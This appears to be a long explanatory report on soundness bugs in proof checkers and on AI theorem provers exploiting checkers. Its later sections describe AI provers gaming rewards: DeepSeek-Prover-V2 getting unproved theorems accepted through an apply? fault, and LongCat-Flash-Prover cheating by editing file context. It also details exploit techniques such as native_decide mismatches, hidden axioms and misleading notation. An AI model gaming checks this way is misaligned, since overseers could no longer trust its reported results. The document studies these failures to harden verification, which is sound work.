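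They also have to trust the tools that turn that code into a running program. *Trust*, a guide that draws on a list by Carneiro, lists Lean's compiler, which translates Lean into C, and the C compiler, which translates that C into machine code. It also lists every hand-written replacement function. Many of Lean's basic functions have one definition for proofs and a faster version for running that a programmer wrote separately in Lean or C. The kernel does not check that the two agree.

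When Voss (2025), in *Trusting native_decide*, asked Carneiro how confident he was that Lean's own replacements were consistent, Carneiro answered "it's definitely not" and gave input and output as an example. Lean's logic represents the state of the outside world as a value that a program passes along. A program can keep an old copy of this value and reuse it, which in the logic returns the world to its earlier state. The compiled program ignores the value, so the real world does not go back. A proof about the program can then contradict what happens when it runs.

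Simpler functions have had mismatches too. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, December 2025) describes one in a function that can add up part of an array. If the user asked it to stop at a position beyond the end, the logical definition stopped at the last element, but the fast version returned the starting value. For the array 1, 2, 3, the sum was 6 in the logic and 0 in the compiled code. Within an hour, Böving posted a fix that changed the logical definition to match the fast version. By the next morning, GasStationManager had reported that the AI tool Claude Code had found an input that made the fixed version crash. cmlsharp suggested proving that the fast array functions agree with their definitions as long as the array's length fits the computer's number format, which would rule out this kind of mismatch for every input.

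### The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for n > 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof is long, and the AI company Anthropic's Lean version is 13 million lines long. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a Lean "proof" short enough to fit in a screenshot, along with its check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the "proof" exploits a mismatch in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits came across the mismatch while trying out a code-review method with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6.

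The function's logical definition returns the empty string when asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, because nothing is there. The native code returned the whole string instead. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction in one line of proof.

The mismatch affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The native code had a memory-safety problem and also gave the wrong answer, so it needed two fixes. The developer hargoniX opened a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged about 90 minutes later. Five days after the report, Rob23oba fixed the remaining disagreement between the code and the definition. Version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the patch.

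Trail of Bits says that this was not a kernel soundness issue. The kernel correctly verified that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms used, but one of those axioms was false. The axiom report lists it as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, alongside the three standard axioms, and it records the result of the compiled calculation. Carneiro had made the same distinction in 2023, when he wrote that a proof of False counts as a soundness bug in the kernel or its theory if it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

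The mismatch was almost harmless for honest users, who have no reason to cut a string at such a position. But an adversarial prover that is allowed to use `native_decide` can search the entire library of fast replacements for a single mismatch.

### Living without native evaluation

The simplest defence is to reject every proof that uses native evaluation, as Mathlib already does. AI provers have made this rule less convenient. GasStationManager found that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 all used `native_decide` in proofs, mostly for small and harmless calculations, and proposed accepting such a step only if a person or another AI could prove the same goal without it. An AI agent built to do this eventually succeeded on the proofs tried, which were Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few by Kimina Prover. These calculations were small,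 though, and Böving pointed out that a step-by-step record for a certificate of several gigabytes would be too large for the kernel to handle.

Formally verifying the compiler would also deal with large calculations, but Böving said that the developers did not want to repair proofs each time they changed the compiler. He thought a separate, trusted engine for running calculations was more realistic. In the discussion with Voss, Jason Rute suggested a new tactic that would produce proofs the kernel can check for the most common calculations. He also suggested faster kernel code with a proof of correctness. Both would reduce the need for native evaluation.

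### What the axiom report has missed

All of this depends on the axiom report, which has sometimes been incomplete. For native evaluation, Lean's kernel used to call compiled code in the middle of a check. In October 2023, Carneiro showed that a proof could trigger this without leaving any entry in the report. His program read a random byte, so it could return different results for the same input, which Lean's logic assumes is impossible. He evaluated it twice, and if the first result was false and the second true, which happened a quarter of the time, he had a proof of False with no listed axioms. The developers fixed this bug with the label `Lean.trustCompiler`, which has marked such proofs since version 4.2.0-rc2.

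Lean's axiom report used to omit axioms that appeared only inside another axiom, so a theorem proved with `native_decide` could lack the entry that marks its use. The Lean Language Reference records the fix in its release notes.

Even a complete report did not show whether a use of native evaluation came from a well-tested tactic or from something planted to deceive, because every use produced the same entries. Carneiro demonstrated this in May 2025 by giving the compiler a false rule, hiding the traces, and making the name of a respectable tactic refer to the resulting contradiction. The report showed only the entry that an honest use of the tactic would have produced, and printing the definitions involved revealed nothing odd.

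The developers changed the design in early 2026 so that the kernel no longer calls the compiler, as Breitner (2026) explained in *Heads up*. The tactic now runs the calculation and asserts the result as an axiom, with a separate axiom for each calculation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) dates the release with this change to 27 March. Each axiom's name includes the name of the tactic, and a user can click on it to find where the axiom was created. The axiom is also an ordinary equation, which a suspicious reader can try to prove or refute by other means. In Carneiro's demonstration, that equation would have contradicted the program's own definition.

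Isabelle's taint has also had a gap. Kubota compared several systems on the Isabelle mailing list and attached an example that used type classes to hide the taint left by a `sorry`. Type classes let a system choose the meaning of a symbol such as + from the types of the values around it.

An axiom report also can't expose a flaw in the kernel, since a proof that exploits one may need no extra axioms. And it doesn't protect against code in the proof file that adds an unchecked theorem directly to Lean's table, which is a reason to recheck the stored proofs in a separate program.

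### Statements that mislead the reader

The report also doesn't help when a valid proof establishes something other than what the reader thinks. For example, `1 / 2 = 0` is a theorem in Lean because, unless the user specifies otherwise, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. A reader who has fractions in mind would mistake the theorem for a contradiction.

An adversarial AI prover can go much further, because the Lean file it writes can change what symbols mean by defining its own notation and type class instances. Suppose a file redefines ^ so that xⁿ is always 1. Fermat's equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the theorem is trivial to prove. It would still look like Fermat's Last Theorem, with check marks beside it and no suspicious axioms. The Lean Language Reference explains that the marks apply to the statement as Lean interprets it, using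 the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports.

The checking tool *LeanParanoia* rejects files that contain phrases such as "local notation" or "local instance", which catches the obvious cases. Users are safer if they write the statement in a separate file and have a program compare it with what the AI proved. They then need to examine only that file and the definitions it relies on. Some independent checkers can also print a statement in a raw form that custom notation doesn't affect.

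The way a system prints formulas can also mislead users. If a system allowed any text as a variable name and printed it unchanged, a variable named `False` would look exactly like the contradiction, and a harmless theorem about that variable could appear to show that the system is inconsistent. If the user copied the printed theorem back in, the system would read `False` as the contradiction and arrive at a different formula. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) takes its title from this kind of failure. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. Kubota reports that Wiedijk tested HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems for this property, acting as a malicious user. HOL Zero's designer, Mark Adams, addressed the problem by adding type labels wherever a printed formula would otherwise be ambiguous.

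Parsing a printed formula back in won't reveal an error that the printer and the parser share. If a system prints "true" as "false" and also reads "false" as "true", every formula comes back unchanged, while the user sees the opposite of what the kernel proved. Kubota therefore wanted systems to also meet a condition that Adams called faithfulness. He doubted that highly interactive systems could ever be immune to a malicious user, and thought simpler checkers such as HOL Zero had a better chance.

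## The record of soundness bugs in proof checkers

Placeholders, false axioms and misleading notation can all produce a worthless theorem even when the kernel works correctly. Kernels also have bugs. Rocq's developers keep an unusually detailed public list of their kernel's bugs, going back to version 8.0. One developer says in the forum discussion *Coq trusted kernel code size* that the list is approximate and that they try to track soundness bugs the way other projects track critical security bugs.

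### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, the copy of the list that the operating system Debian distributes with Coq 8.20, has 56 entries. Six of these bugs were still open, and the list describes another as fixed and probably not exploitable. It sorts the remaining 49, all fixed, by the part of the system they affected:

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 19 |
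| Universes | 7 |
| Typing rules | 6 |
| Axioms in the standard library | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Evaluation is the largest source of soundness bugs in Rocq. Besides its ordinary evaluator, Rocq has two faster ones, one that runs calculations on a virtual machine and one that runs them as native code. Seventeen of the 19 evaluation bugs affected at least one of these two. Both are part of the trusted kernel, according to a reply in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* A proof that exploits a bug in either one therefore adds nothing to the list of axioms Rocq reports, whereas a proof that uses Lean's `native_decide` does add an axiom to Lean's list.

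Some of the evaluation bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, the virtual machine could confuse two constructors of a type with more than 256 constructors. If a type lists 300 colours and the machine treats two of them as the same, a user can define a function that returns true for one and false for the other. Equal inputs must give equal outputs, so true equals false. In another case, the native compiler gave two different Rocq names the same name in its output, which was enough to equate True with False.

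The table undercounts bugs in some parts of the kernel, because a bug can involve several parts but is listed under only one. Universes appear in the title or component description of fifteen entries, and modules, which are packages of definitions that users can combine and reuse, appear in eight. The guard checker, which checks that recursive functions call themselves only on smaller inputs, has no heading of its own but appears in five entries.

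Many of the bugs lasted for years. In May 2006, a developer added template polymorphism, which lets a type such as "list" work in several universes without the user mentioning them. The list attributes four bugs to this feature. Developers fixed them in October 2011, January 2014, August 2019 and November 2019. The 2011 bug was a special case of the one from August 2019, so the first fix blocked one way to derive a contradiction but left others available for almost eight years. The developer in the forum discussion calls template polymorphism "outright broken" and the module system "fuzzy".

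Users had also noticed that new features bring new bugs. A participant in *What do you think of axioms?* says that two critical bugs in primitive projections were found soon after the feature was introduced. By the list's dates, developers fixed both within about two years of writing the code. A far more basic mistake, in which the native evaluator compared the wrong parts of function types, lasted longer, from version 8.5 until 8.16.1. Its risk is listed as "systematic".

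### Newer bugs and open ones

The guard checker has continued to cause problems since that edition of the list. Rocq Prover's *All Releases* records a fix for incorrect guard checking in version 9.1.0, from September 2025. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed*, a 2026 security advisory, describes a recursive function that passes itself to a second recursive function. The second can then call the first on an input that isn't smaller, and the guard checker doesn't detect this. Another advisory, VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, describes a function that rewrites its input's type using an equation between types. The guard checker should then recheck which parts of the input count as smaller, but it relies on information that the rewriting has changed.

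*Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) reports early work on describing Rocq's guard checker formally. Lean's kernel relies on recursors instead of a guard checker, so guard checker bugs cannot occur in it.

A bug in how Rocq handles a setting can do as much damage as a bug in its rules. Users can turn off universe checking inside a module, and Rocq should restore the setting when the module ends. VulnCheck's *Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* explains that Rocq kept two copies of the setting and restored only one. Rocq then reported that checking was on, while the kernel still accepted inconsistent universes. This made it possible to prove False without any axioms, using Hurkens' paradox, a shorter relative of Girard's. The bug affected versions up to 9.2.0, and Red Hat's tracker shows that Fedora closed its report in October 2026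 with a package of version 9.3.0.

Of the six open bugs in the Debian copy, two could corrupt memory and two need a plugin or a specially made compiled file. The remaining two leave gaps in `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's report of what a theorem depends on. VulnCheck's *Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes one of these gaps. A module can prove False with universe checking turned off, then pass the result on in a way that loses the record of this, so the report shows no assumptions. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the file.

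The list rates many bugs by how likely someone is to trigger them by accident. One open bug has a risk of "none" because an attacker would need a crafted file, and another is described as unlikely to do more than crash the program "outside a deliberate attack". These ratings make sense for honest users, but an adversarial prover would be attacking deliberately and may well be able to craft such a file. Someone checking an AI's proofs should therefore ignore the ratings and consider only what each bug would allow.

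### How a missing condition becomes a proof of False

Many soundness bugs come from code that fails to check a condition attached to a rule of inference. Substitution is the classic example. In the mailing-list thread that Schmalz started, HOL Zero's author writes that most or perhaps all HOL systems have had problems with such operations. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light, HOL Zero and Isabelle/HOL.

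Suppose a checker lets users replace a variable with any expression, without further conditions:

1. For every number x, there is a number y such that y ≠ x. (This is true, since y could be x + 1.)
2. What holds for every x also holds for a particular number, which may happen to be called y. Replace x with y: there is a number y such that y ≠ y.
3. Every number equals itself, so step 2 is a contradiction.

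Step 2 goes wrong because it uses the letter y for two different things. The user meant a particular number, but the phrase "there is a number y" captures the letter. A correct checker renames the inner variable first, which gives the harmless statement "there is a number z such that z ≠ y".

Rocq avoids clashes between names by numbering its variables, a method that de Bruijn invented. The kernel then has to adjust the numbers whenever it moves an expression, and at least four entries on Rocq's list come from mistakes in these adjustments. One of them, a missing adjustment in the guard checker, probably dated from version 5.10. Bruno Barras, who found it, fixed it in December 2008.

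Isabelle's best-known soundness problem came from definitions. A definition normally can't cause a contradiction, because it only introduces a new name for something that already exists. This is no longer true if the definition is circular, so the system has to check for cycles. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu studied a kind of cycle that Isabelle missed:

1. Declare a truth value c, but don't yet say whether it is true or false.
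2. Define a type T whose values are the members of the set {true, c}.
3. Define c as the statement "T has two different values".

If c is true, the set in step 2 has only one member, so T has one value and c is false. If c is false, the set contains both true and false, so T has two values and c is true. Either way there is a contradiction.

Isabelle allows step 3 to come after step 2 because of overloading, which lets users declare a symbol such as + once and define it later for different types. Isabelle's check for circular definitions followed only dependencies between constants, so it missed this circle, which runs from c to the type T and back to c. In 2015, Kunčar and Popescu proved that definitions are safe if they don't overlap and if no chain of dependencies, through constants or types, goes on forever. Isabelle's developers then extended the check to types.

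### Flaws in the logic and flaws in the code

The substitution bug and the Isabelle cycle need different fixes. Logic textbooks state the condition on substitution, so a checker that ignores it implements a sound logic incorrectly, and its code must be corrected. Isabelle followed its designers' rules for definitions, but those rules allowed the cycle, so the rules had to change. A second team writing a checker from the same rules would probably have avoided the substitution bug but reproduced the Isabelle cycle.

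Rocq's list contains both kinds. The confusion of constructors was purely a coding error. By contrast, another entry concerns a library of real numbers that Rocq's developers added in June 2002. Its axioms contradicted a rule that let a type in Set, the universe of ordinary data types, refer to all types in Set, including itself. The developers resolved this in October 2004 by changing the logic so that the rule no longer applied by default.

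Another contradiction went unnoticed for much longer. A library of sets, present since version 6.1, used propositional extensionality (`propext` in Lean) as an axiom. In 2014, people discovered that this axiom contradicted Rocq's rule for recursive functions. Both had seemed reasonable, and the developers kept the axiom and tightened the rule. The list doesn't label this a bug in the usual sense, although it describes the library as inconsistent from the very beginning. Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3's theory is meant to rule out contradictions like this, but it can't rule out mistakes in the kernel's code.

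People also sometimes call a system broken when it has no soundness bug. In *What is the subject reduction debate?* (Rute, 2022), Lean users discuss a complaint from Rocq users that, in Lean, replacing part of a validly typed term with an equal part can produce a term without a valid type. This happens because the kernel may accept that x equals y and that y equals z but fail to confirm that x equals z. The kernel can therefore reject a reasonable proof, but the problem doesn't make it accept a false one. Patrick Massot pointed out that nobody had met the problem outside examples built to show it.

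### Wrong answers from automated solvers

Many verification tools rely on SMT solvers such as cvc5 or Z3 instead of a small kernel. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. To show that a program is safe, a tool uses the solver to search for an input that makes the program misbehave. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists. Unless the solver also supplies a certificate that another program can check, users have to trust the entire solver, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

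TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a wrong answer that the company's engineers came across in cvc5. They were testing NAVe, their tool for verifying zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Such programs calculate in a finite field, where numbers wrap around after reaching a large prime. The engineers reduced the problem to a single equation:

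1. The solver receives 2a + b = 4, where a and b can be any numbers in the field. One solution is a = 2 and b = 0.
2. The solver recognises 2a + b as the formula for a two-digit binary number with the digits a and b.
3. Two binary digits can represent at most 3, so the solver concludes that the equation has no solution.

Step 3 is correct only if a and b are each 0 or 1, which the equation doesn't require. If a proof assistant accepted the answer as a theorem, a user could combine it with the solution in step 1 to prove False.

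The code already contained a test for whether a and b were binary digits, but it ran only after the solver had given its answer. TBTL's fix moved six lines so that the test came first, and the change entered cvc5 on 27 February 2026. One equation of this kind is enough to make the solver reject a much longer formula, so NAVe could have declared a faulty program safe. TBTL notes that the open-source version of Picus, another verification tool, uses the same part of cvc5.

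The tools used to build a solver can cause errors too. A bug in the GCC compiler once made MiniSat, a well-known SAT solver, report that a problem had no solution when it had one, and reading MiniSat's source code would not have revealed the cause.

Certificates move much of this trust to a smaller checker, but the checker still has to interpret the problem correctly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for untrusted solvers. One part of the system defined the meaning of AIR, a language that the verification tool Verus uses to prepare questions for a solver. It failed four of six independent reviews, even though the agents' own validator reported full success every time. In one failed review, the reviewer found that two programs in the chain split a specially written symbol into different pieces, so the system certified a false claim even though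 the solver's work had passed its check.

### Why bug counts are hard to compare

The number of reported soundness bugs is an unreliable basis for ranking proof assistants, because systems with few known bugs can gain a reputation for having none. In *Fetzer*, a 2019 message to a mailing list on system safety, Tudor says that to his knowledge nobody had ever shown an LCF-style prover to be unsound, despite a huge amount of use. His company had used one such prover, ProofPower, to verify 350,000 lines of flight software for the Typhoon fighter aircraft. But HOL Zero's author had already described substitution errors in most HOL systems, and Kunčar and Popescu had published their work on Isabelle four years before Tudor's message.

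Isabelle and HOL Light may still partly deserve their reputation for soundness. Their kernels leave out many of the features that cause soundness bugs in Rocq. If they have had fewer bugs after decades of heavy use, that is evidence for their design, but it is hard to say how strong, because the number of reported bugs also depends on how many people looked and how hard.

Suppose checker A has 20 soundness bugs, of which people have found 10, and checker B has 40, of which people have found 2. B then has 38 undiscovered bugs and A has 10, although the public record makes B look five times safer.

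If a popular feature sometimes gives wrong answers, a large user community will probably notice, but a hole that requires a bizarre definition may stay hidden until somebody reads the code to try to break it. Even Metamath's very short verifiers have had such holes. A programmer who examined them found soundness bugs in a couple of the major ones, and thought that others had missed the bugs because few people use Metamath and even fewer study its verifiers.

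Rocq's record shows how much a few dedicated people can affect the number of bugs found. Debian's copy of the list names Gaëtan Gilbert, alone or with others, as a finder of 13 of the 56 bugs. Without his work, the list would be shorter because more bugs would have remained undetected in the kernel. Keeping a list also makes Rocq look worse than projects whose bugs are harder to count because they aren't collected in one place. HOL Zero's author went further in encouraging reports by offering $100 for soundness bugs and publishing a list of the vulnerabilities people found.

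Tests do little to correct for these differences. Carneiro writes that testing is better at catching frequent, minor faults, whereas soundness bugs usually come from errors that developers didn't anticipate and so didn't test for. He therefore also recommends independent reimplementation and formal verification.

The number of reports can also rise quickly when a new way of searching appears. In 2026, researchers found seven bugs in Rocq with the help of the AI model Claude. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) mentions four soundness problems in Lean found with AI help and fixed in two releases. Most of the increase probably comes from the new way of searching, since the kernels can hardly have become so much worse in a few months.

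A fair comparison would measure bugs found per unit of effort, with similar searchers and methods on each system. Without that, a long list of repaired bugs and a short list from a system that few people have tried to break are both weak evidence about how many bugs remain. The kinds of bugs found are more useful to a user than the number. If most of Rocq's problems come from fast evaluation, a checker without fast evaluation avoids most of them. coqchk is such a checker, and 16 of the 19 evaluation bugs on the list never affected it.

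### Whether kernel bugs have spoiled published theorems

Nobody appears to have withdrawn a published theorem because of a kernel bug. In the thread that Schmalz started, Paulson writes that he has "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover", but that he has seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. This is one person's experience, but Paulson has worked on proof assistants since Edinburgh LCF.

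The closest case is the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted in 2026. It appeared in an online repository three days before someone reduced it to a short proof of False, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Honest work should survive most kernel bugs. A mathematician usually has an informal argument for a theorem before formalising it, and that argument would still stand if the formal proof turned out to rely on a bug. Developers also recheck large libraries whenever the kernel changes, so a proof that depended on a bug would usually fail once the bug was fixed. Some errors may remain in old proofs that nobody runs any more.

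Some bugs could have affected ordinary mathematics. In 2014, Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on the Mathematical Components library and found that Rocq wasn't saving certain universe constraints in its compiled files. According to the list, users could have exploited this bug by mistake. The multiplication bug on 32-bit computers was worse because it made any calculation with one of Rocq's types of large numbers wrong.

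Published theorems have a good record mostly because of how people have used these systems. In the 2022 discussion about Lean, Massot said that users could live with a soundness bug if it were artificial enough, though Rute doubted that Massot spoke for the community. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, wrote, "We're trying to type in proofs here, not exploit the system". Arthur Paulino replied that the concern was unintentional exploitation, and described what he called a weird scenario in which an AI learns to abuse the bug.

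## What happens when an AI searches for flaws in a checker

Paulino's scenario came true in 2025. An AI trained to write Lean proofs learned, without being asked to look for faults, to get incomplete proofs accepted by using a fault in the software around the kernel. In 2026, people used AI models to search for faults deliberately, and the models helped them find proofs of False that the kernels of Rocq and Lean accepted.

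### How often a rare flaw turns up

Suppose that each attempted proof has a probability q of hitting a flaw that gets it accepted, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt misses with probability 1 − q, so N attempts all miss with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Here is what that gives for a flaw that one attempt in a billion would hit, a figure chosen purely for illustration:

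| Attempts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| A million | 0.1% |
| A hundred million | 10% |
| A billion | 63% |
| Ten billion | 99.995% |

Mathematicians who wrote a million proofs would probably never meet a flaw that only one proof in ten billion triggers, and could reasonably call their checker reliable. AI provers work on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training process that makes 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts, in every iteration. It passes a million attempts in its 123rd iteration. But ten billion attempts would take about 1.2 million iterations, so a single run of a few thousand iterations would probably still miss the flaw.

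The formula treats q as fixed, which can understate the risk. An AI that has read the kernel's source code or learned from earlier bugs might make attempts that are a thousand times more likely to succeed, and it would then need only a thousandth as many. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which can overstate the risk. If a flaw requires a bizarre type definition and the AI never writes definitions of that sort, it won't find the flaw even in a billion attempts.

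If a checker has no flaws, q is zero and searching will never find one. If q is above zero, however small, the chance of finding a flaw approaches certainty as the number of attempts increases. GasStationManager (2025) made the same argument without the formula in *A more robust RL pipeline?*: rewarding a prover directly with the checker's verdict is fine if the checker is perfect, but if it has a flaw, the prover will find it with enough exploration.

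### How training makes an exploit common

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model make many attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a prover, the score is usually 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. If the model happens to get an invalid proof accepted through a flaw in the checker, even once, training can therefore lead it to exploit that flaw regularly.

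A toy model with two strategies and illustrative numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Using an exploit always earns a reward of 1. Trying to prove the theorem honestly succeeds one time in a hundred, so it earns 0.01 on average. Each update multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(0.1 × its average reward), where 0.1 is the learning rate.

Each update multiplies the odds in favour of the exploit by e^(0.1 × 0.99), or about 1.104. If the odds start at one in a million, they become even after ln(1,000,000) / 0.099 updates, which is about 140. The exploit is hard to notice for most of that time because it takes 93 updates to reach 1% of attempts. It then takes another 93 to go from 1% to 99%.

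Making the exploit rarer at the start delays it surprisingly little, because the starting odds enter the formula only through their logarithm. If they start at one in a billion, the odds become even after about 210 updates instead of 140. The difficulty of the problems matters much more. If honest proving succeeded 99% of the time, the exploit would have hardly any advantage, and the same change would take almost 14,000 updates.

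Developers tend to choose hard problems for training, because a prover learns little from problems it always solves. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that were challenging but still solvable for their model. Choosing hard problems also gives an exploit a larger advantage over honest proofs.

The toy model leaves out the search for an exploit. In it, the exploit grows smoothly from the first update, but real training can reinforce only what the AI tries. With 8,192 attempts per iteration, a strategy that the AI uses once in a million attempts would typically first appear after more than a hundred iterations. Training can't amplify the exploit before then, but afterwards it may do so much faster than in the toy model.

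### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, in a small version and one almost a hundred times larger. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of problems from a North American competition for undergraduates. To their surprise, the small model solved 13 that the large one had not, bringing the total to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and the large model did not. They discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

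Doubts appeared within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the small model's proofs in the paper's appendix used the `apply?` tactic and seemed to prove nothing of substance. This tactic searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal and lists suggestions. If none finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that a person can keep working. Lean normally warns about the placeholder.

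The warning went missing in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, and other users pieced together what had happened:

1. The proof used `apply?` on a step that it could not otherwise prove, and Lean inserted a placeholder.
2. The proof also moved between universes in a way that the theorem's statement didn't mention. `Cardinal.toNat` is one way to cause this.
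3. The combination made Lean drop the theorem without a placeholder warning. Lean didn't add the theorem to its table or send it to the kernel.
4. DeepSeek's checking software saw no complaint about a placeholder and counted the problem as solved.

The kernel never received the proofs, so this was not a kernel bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the same explanation and says that the fault affected versions before 4.20.0. Rute didn't know whether anyone had been aware of the fault before DeepSeek's model used it.

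An axiom report would have exposed the trick, because Lean would have given an error saying that the theorem did not exist, instead of the usual listing of `sorryAx`. Rechecking the stored proofs with a separate program is normally a stricter test, but it would not have been enough by itself because the missing theorem was not among them. A user has to confirm that the expected theorem exists before rechecking it.

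Users found at least three affected proofs, but the effect on the published scores was small. One proof solved a problem in miniF2F, a collection of school and olympiad problems. That problem was in the half that DeepSeek used in training, so the proof did not affect the headline result of 217 out of 244 problems in the other half. The other two were PutnamBench solutions by the small model, listed in the appendix. They did not count towards the large model's 49, but the combined total of 62 is probably too high by at least two. The error may be larger, since the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`.

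*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper about a later prover, lists a lower PutnamBench score for the large model: 7.1% with the same number of attempts, which would be about 47 of 658 problems. The paper takes this figure from an outside report and doesn't explain why it is lower, so there is no good reason to blame the `apply?` fault.

In hindsight, the original results showed a sign of trouble. DeepSeek's models can write out their reasoning before a proof or produce the proof directly. Reasoning first helped the small model on every other collection of problems in the paper, but on the hard problems in PutnamBench it solved only 11 with reasoning and 23 without. An exploit that the model had learned only in the mode without reasoning would explain this, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap.

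The forum users disagreed about how to describe the episode. Rute at first presented it as an AI finding and exploiting a subtle bug in Lean, then apologised for being too sensational. Patrick Massot objected that the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which didn't check that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Thomas Zhu thought the model only had to write `apply?` once to discover that it worked, and that it had not introduced the universe change on purpose.

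Rute was also surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` much more, since `apply?` could apparently solve everything. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model for long enough. This fits the toy model, in which an exploit stays rare for a long time before it takes over. Rute's later summary suggests a simpler reason, that `apply?` worked only in proofs that also contained the universe change.

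DeepSeek's researchers had mistaken the exploit for a new mathematical technique. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) credits Ren and colleagues with reporting it, but the Lean users had worked it out first, while the team was on holiday.

The episode is good evidence that a prover can exploit a fault in its checking software without anyone asking it to. It is much weaker evidence that a prover would exploit a kernel bug, because `apply?` is an ordinary tactic that a prover will try sooner or later, whereas most kernel bugs need an unusual definition that an ordinary proof would not contain. The published results don't record how often the trick appeared as training went on, so they can't show how fast it spread.

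### A sudden rise in the pass rate

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does include such a record. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan trained the prover on whether its proofs passed an existing open-source evaluation pipeline. Around the 80th training step, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply, and the researchers investigated why.

The pipeline checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was still the one the researchers had set. But the model could edit everything around the theorem. It could import other files, open different namespaces (which can change what a name refers to), and add lemmas and instances. The model learned to cheat by changing this context, and the pipeline could not detect it because it checked only the theorem's own text for changes.

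The researchers wrote a stricter check that analysed the structure of each file and looked for known forms of cheating. They then went back to step 80 and continued training with the repaired reward. To compare the two versions, they had each of them attempt the same 1,024 problems:

| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax check | 1,003 | 715 |
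| Syntax and matching theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Syntax, matching theorem and no cheating found | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model was nearly perfect on the old checks, but the stricter check rejected 713 of its 999 accepted proofs, or 71%. The model trained with the repaired reward did much worse on the old checks but produced about 75% more proofs that passed the stricter one. Cheating therefore also kept the model from improving as much at mathematics, because training had rewarded it for something other than getting better at proofs.

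Both versions started from the same point, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the cheating, although there was only one run of each kind. The stricter check still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs from the retrained model, so repairing the reward reduced the cheating without ending it. The researchers also used the same check to train and judge that model. If the model had found a way to cheat that the check missed, those proofs would be among the 499 that the check accepted.

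As with DeepSeek, the failure was in the software around the kernel, so the pass rate would have risen even with a perfect kernel.

Checkers that rely on judgement seem easier to exploit than checkers that follow rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares several ways to reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. One used a small language model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer was right. At each stage of training, the researchers compared the rewards on 1,000 problems with the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-4o. After about 450 iterations, the small model's rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts, while the rewards from a program that compared answers by fixed rules stayed close to them.

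That result only partly supports the case for proof checkers. The rule-based program compared final answers and did not check proofs. It also held up in only one training process, which is weak evidence about a much longer one, because a longer search is more likely to find a rare flaw. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so an exploit that both it and the program accepted would not have appeared in the comparison.

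De Moura has said that AI companies' systems try to cheat. If he is right, the published cases are probably not isolated. But his statement is too general to show how often the systems try, how often they succeed, or whether they have ever got past the kernel and not just the software around it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes further and says that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is a wise assumption when designing a checker, but it is too strong as a prediction, because a prover can exploit only the loopholes it comes across. The loopholes in these cases were easy to come across, since one involved a common tactic and the other an editable file.

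### Searching for bugs on purpose

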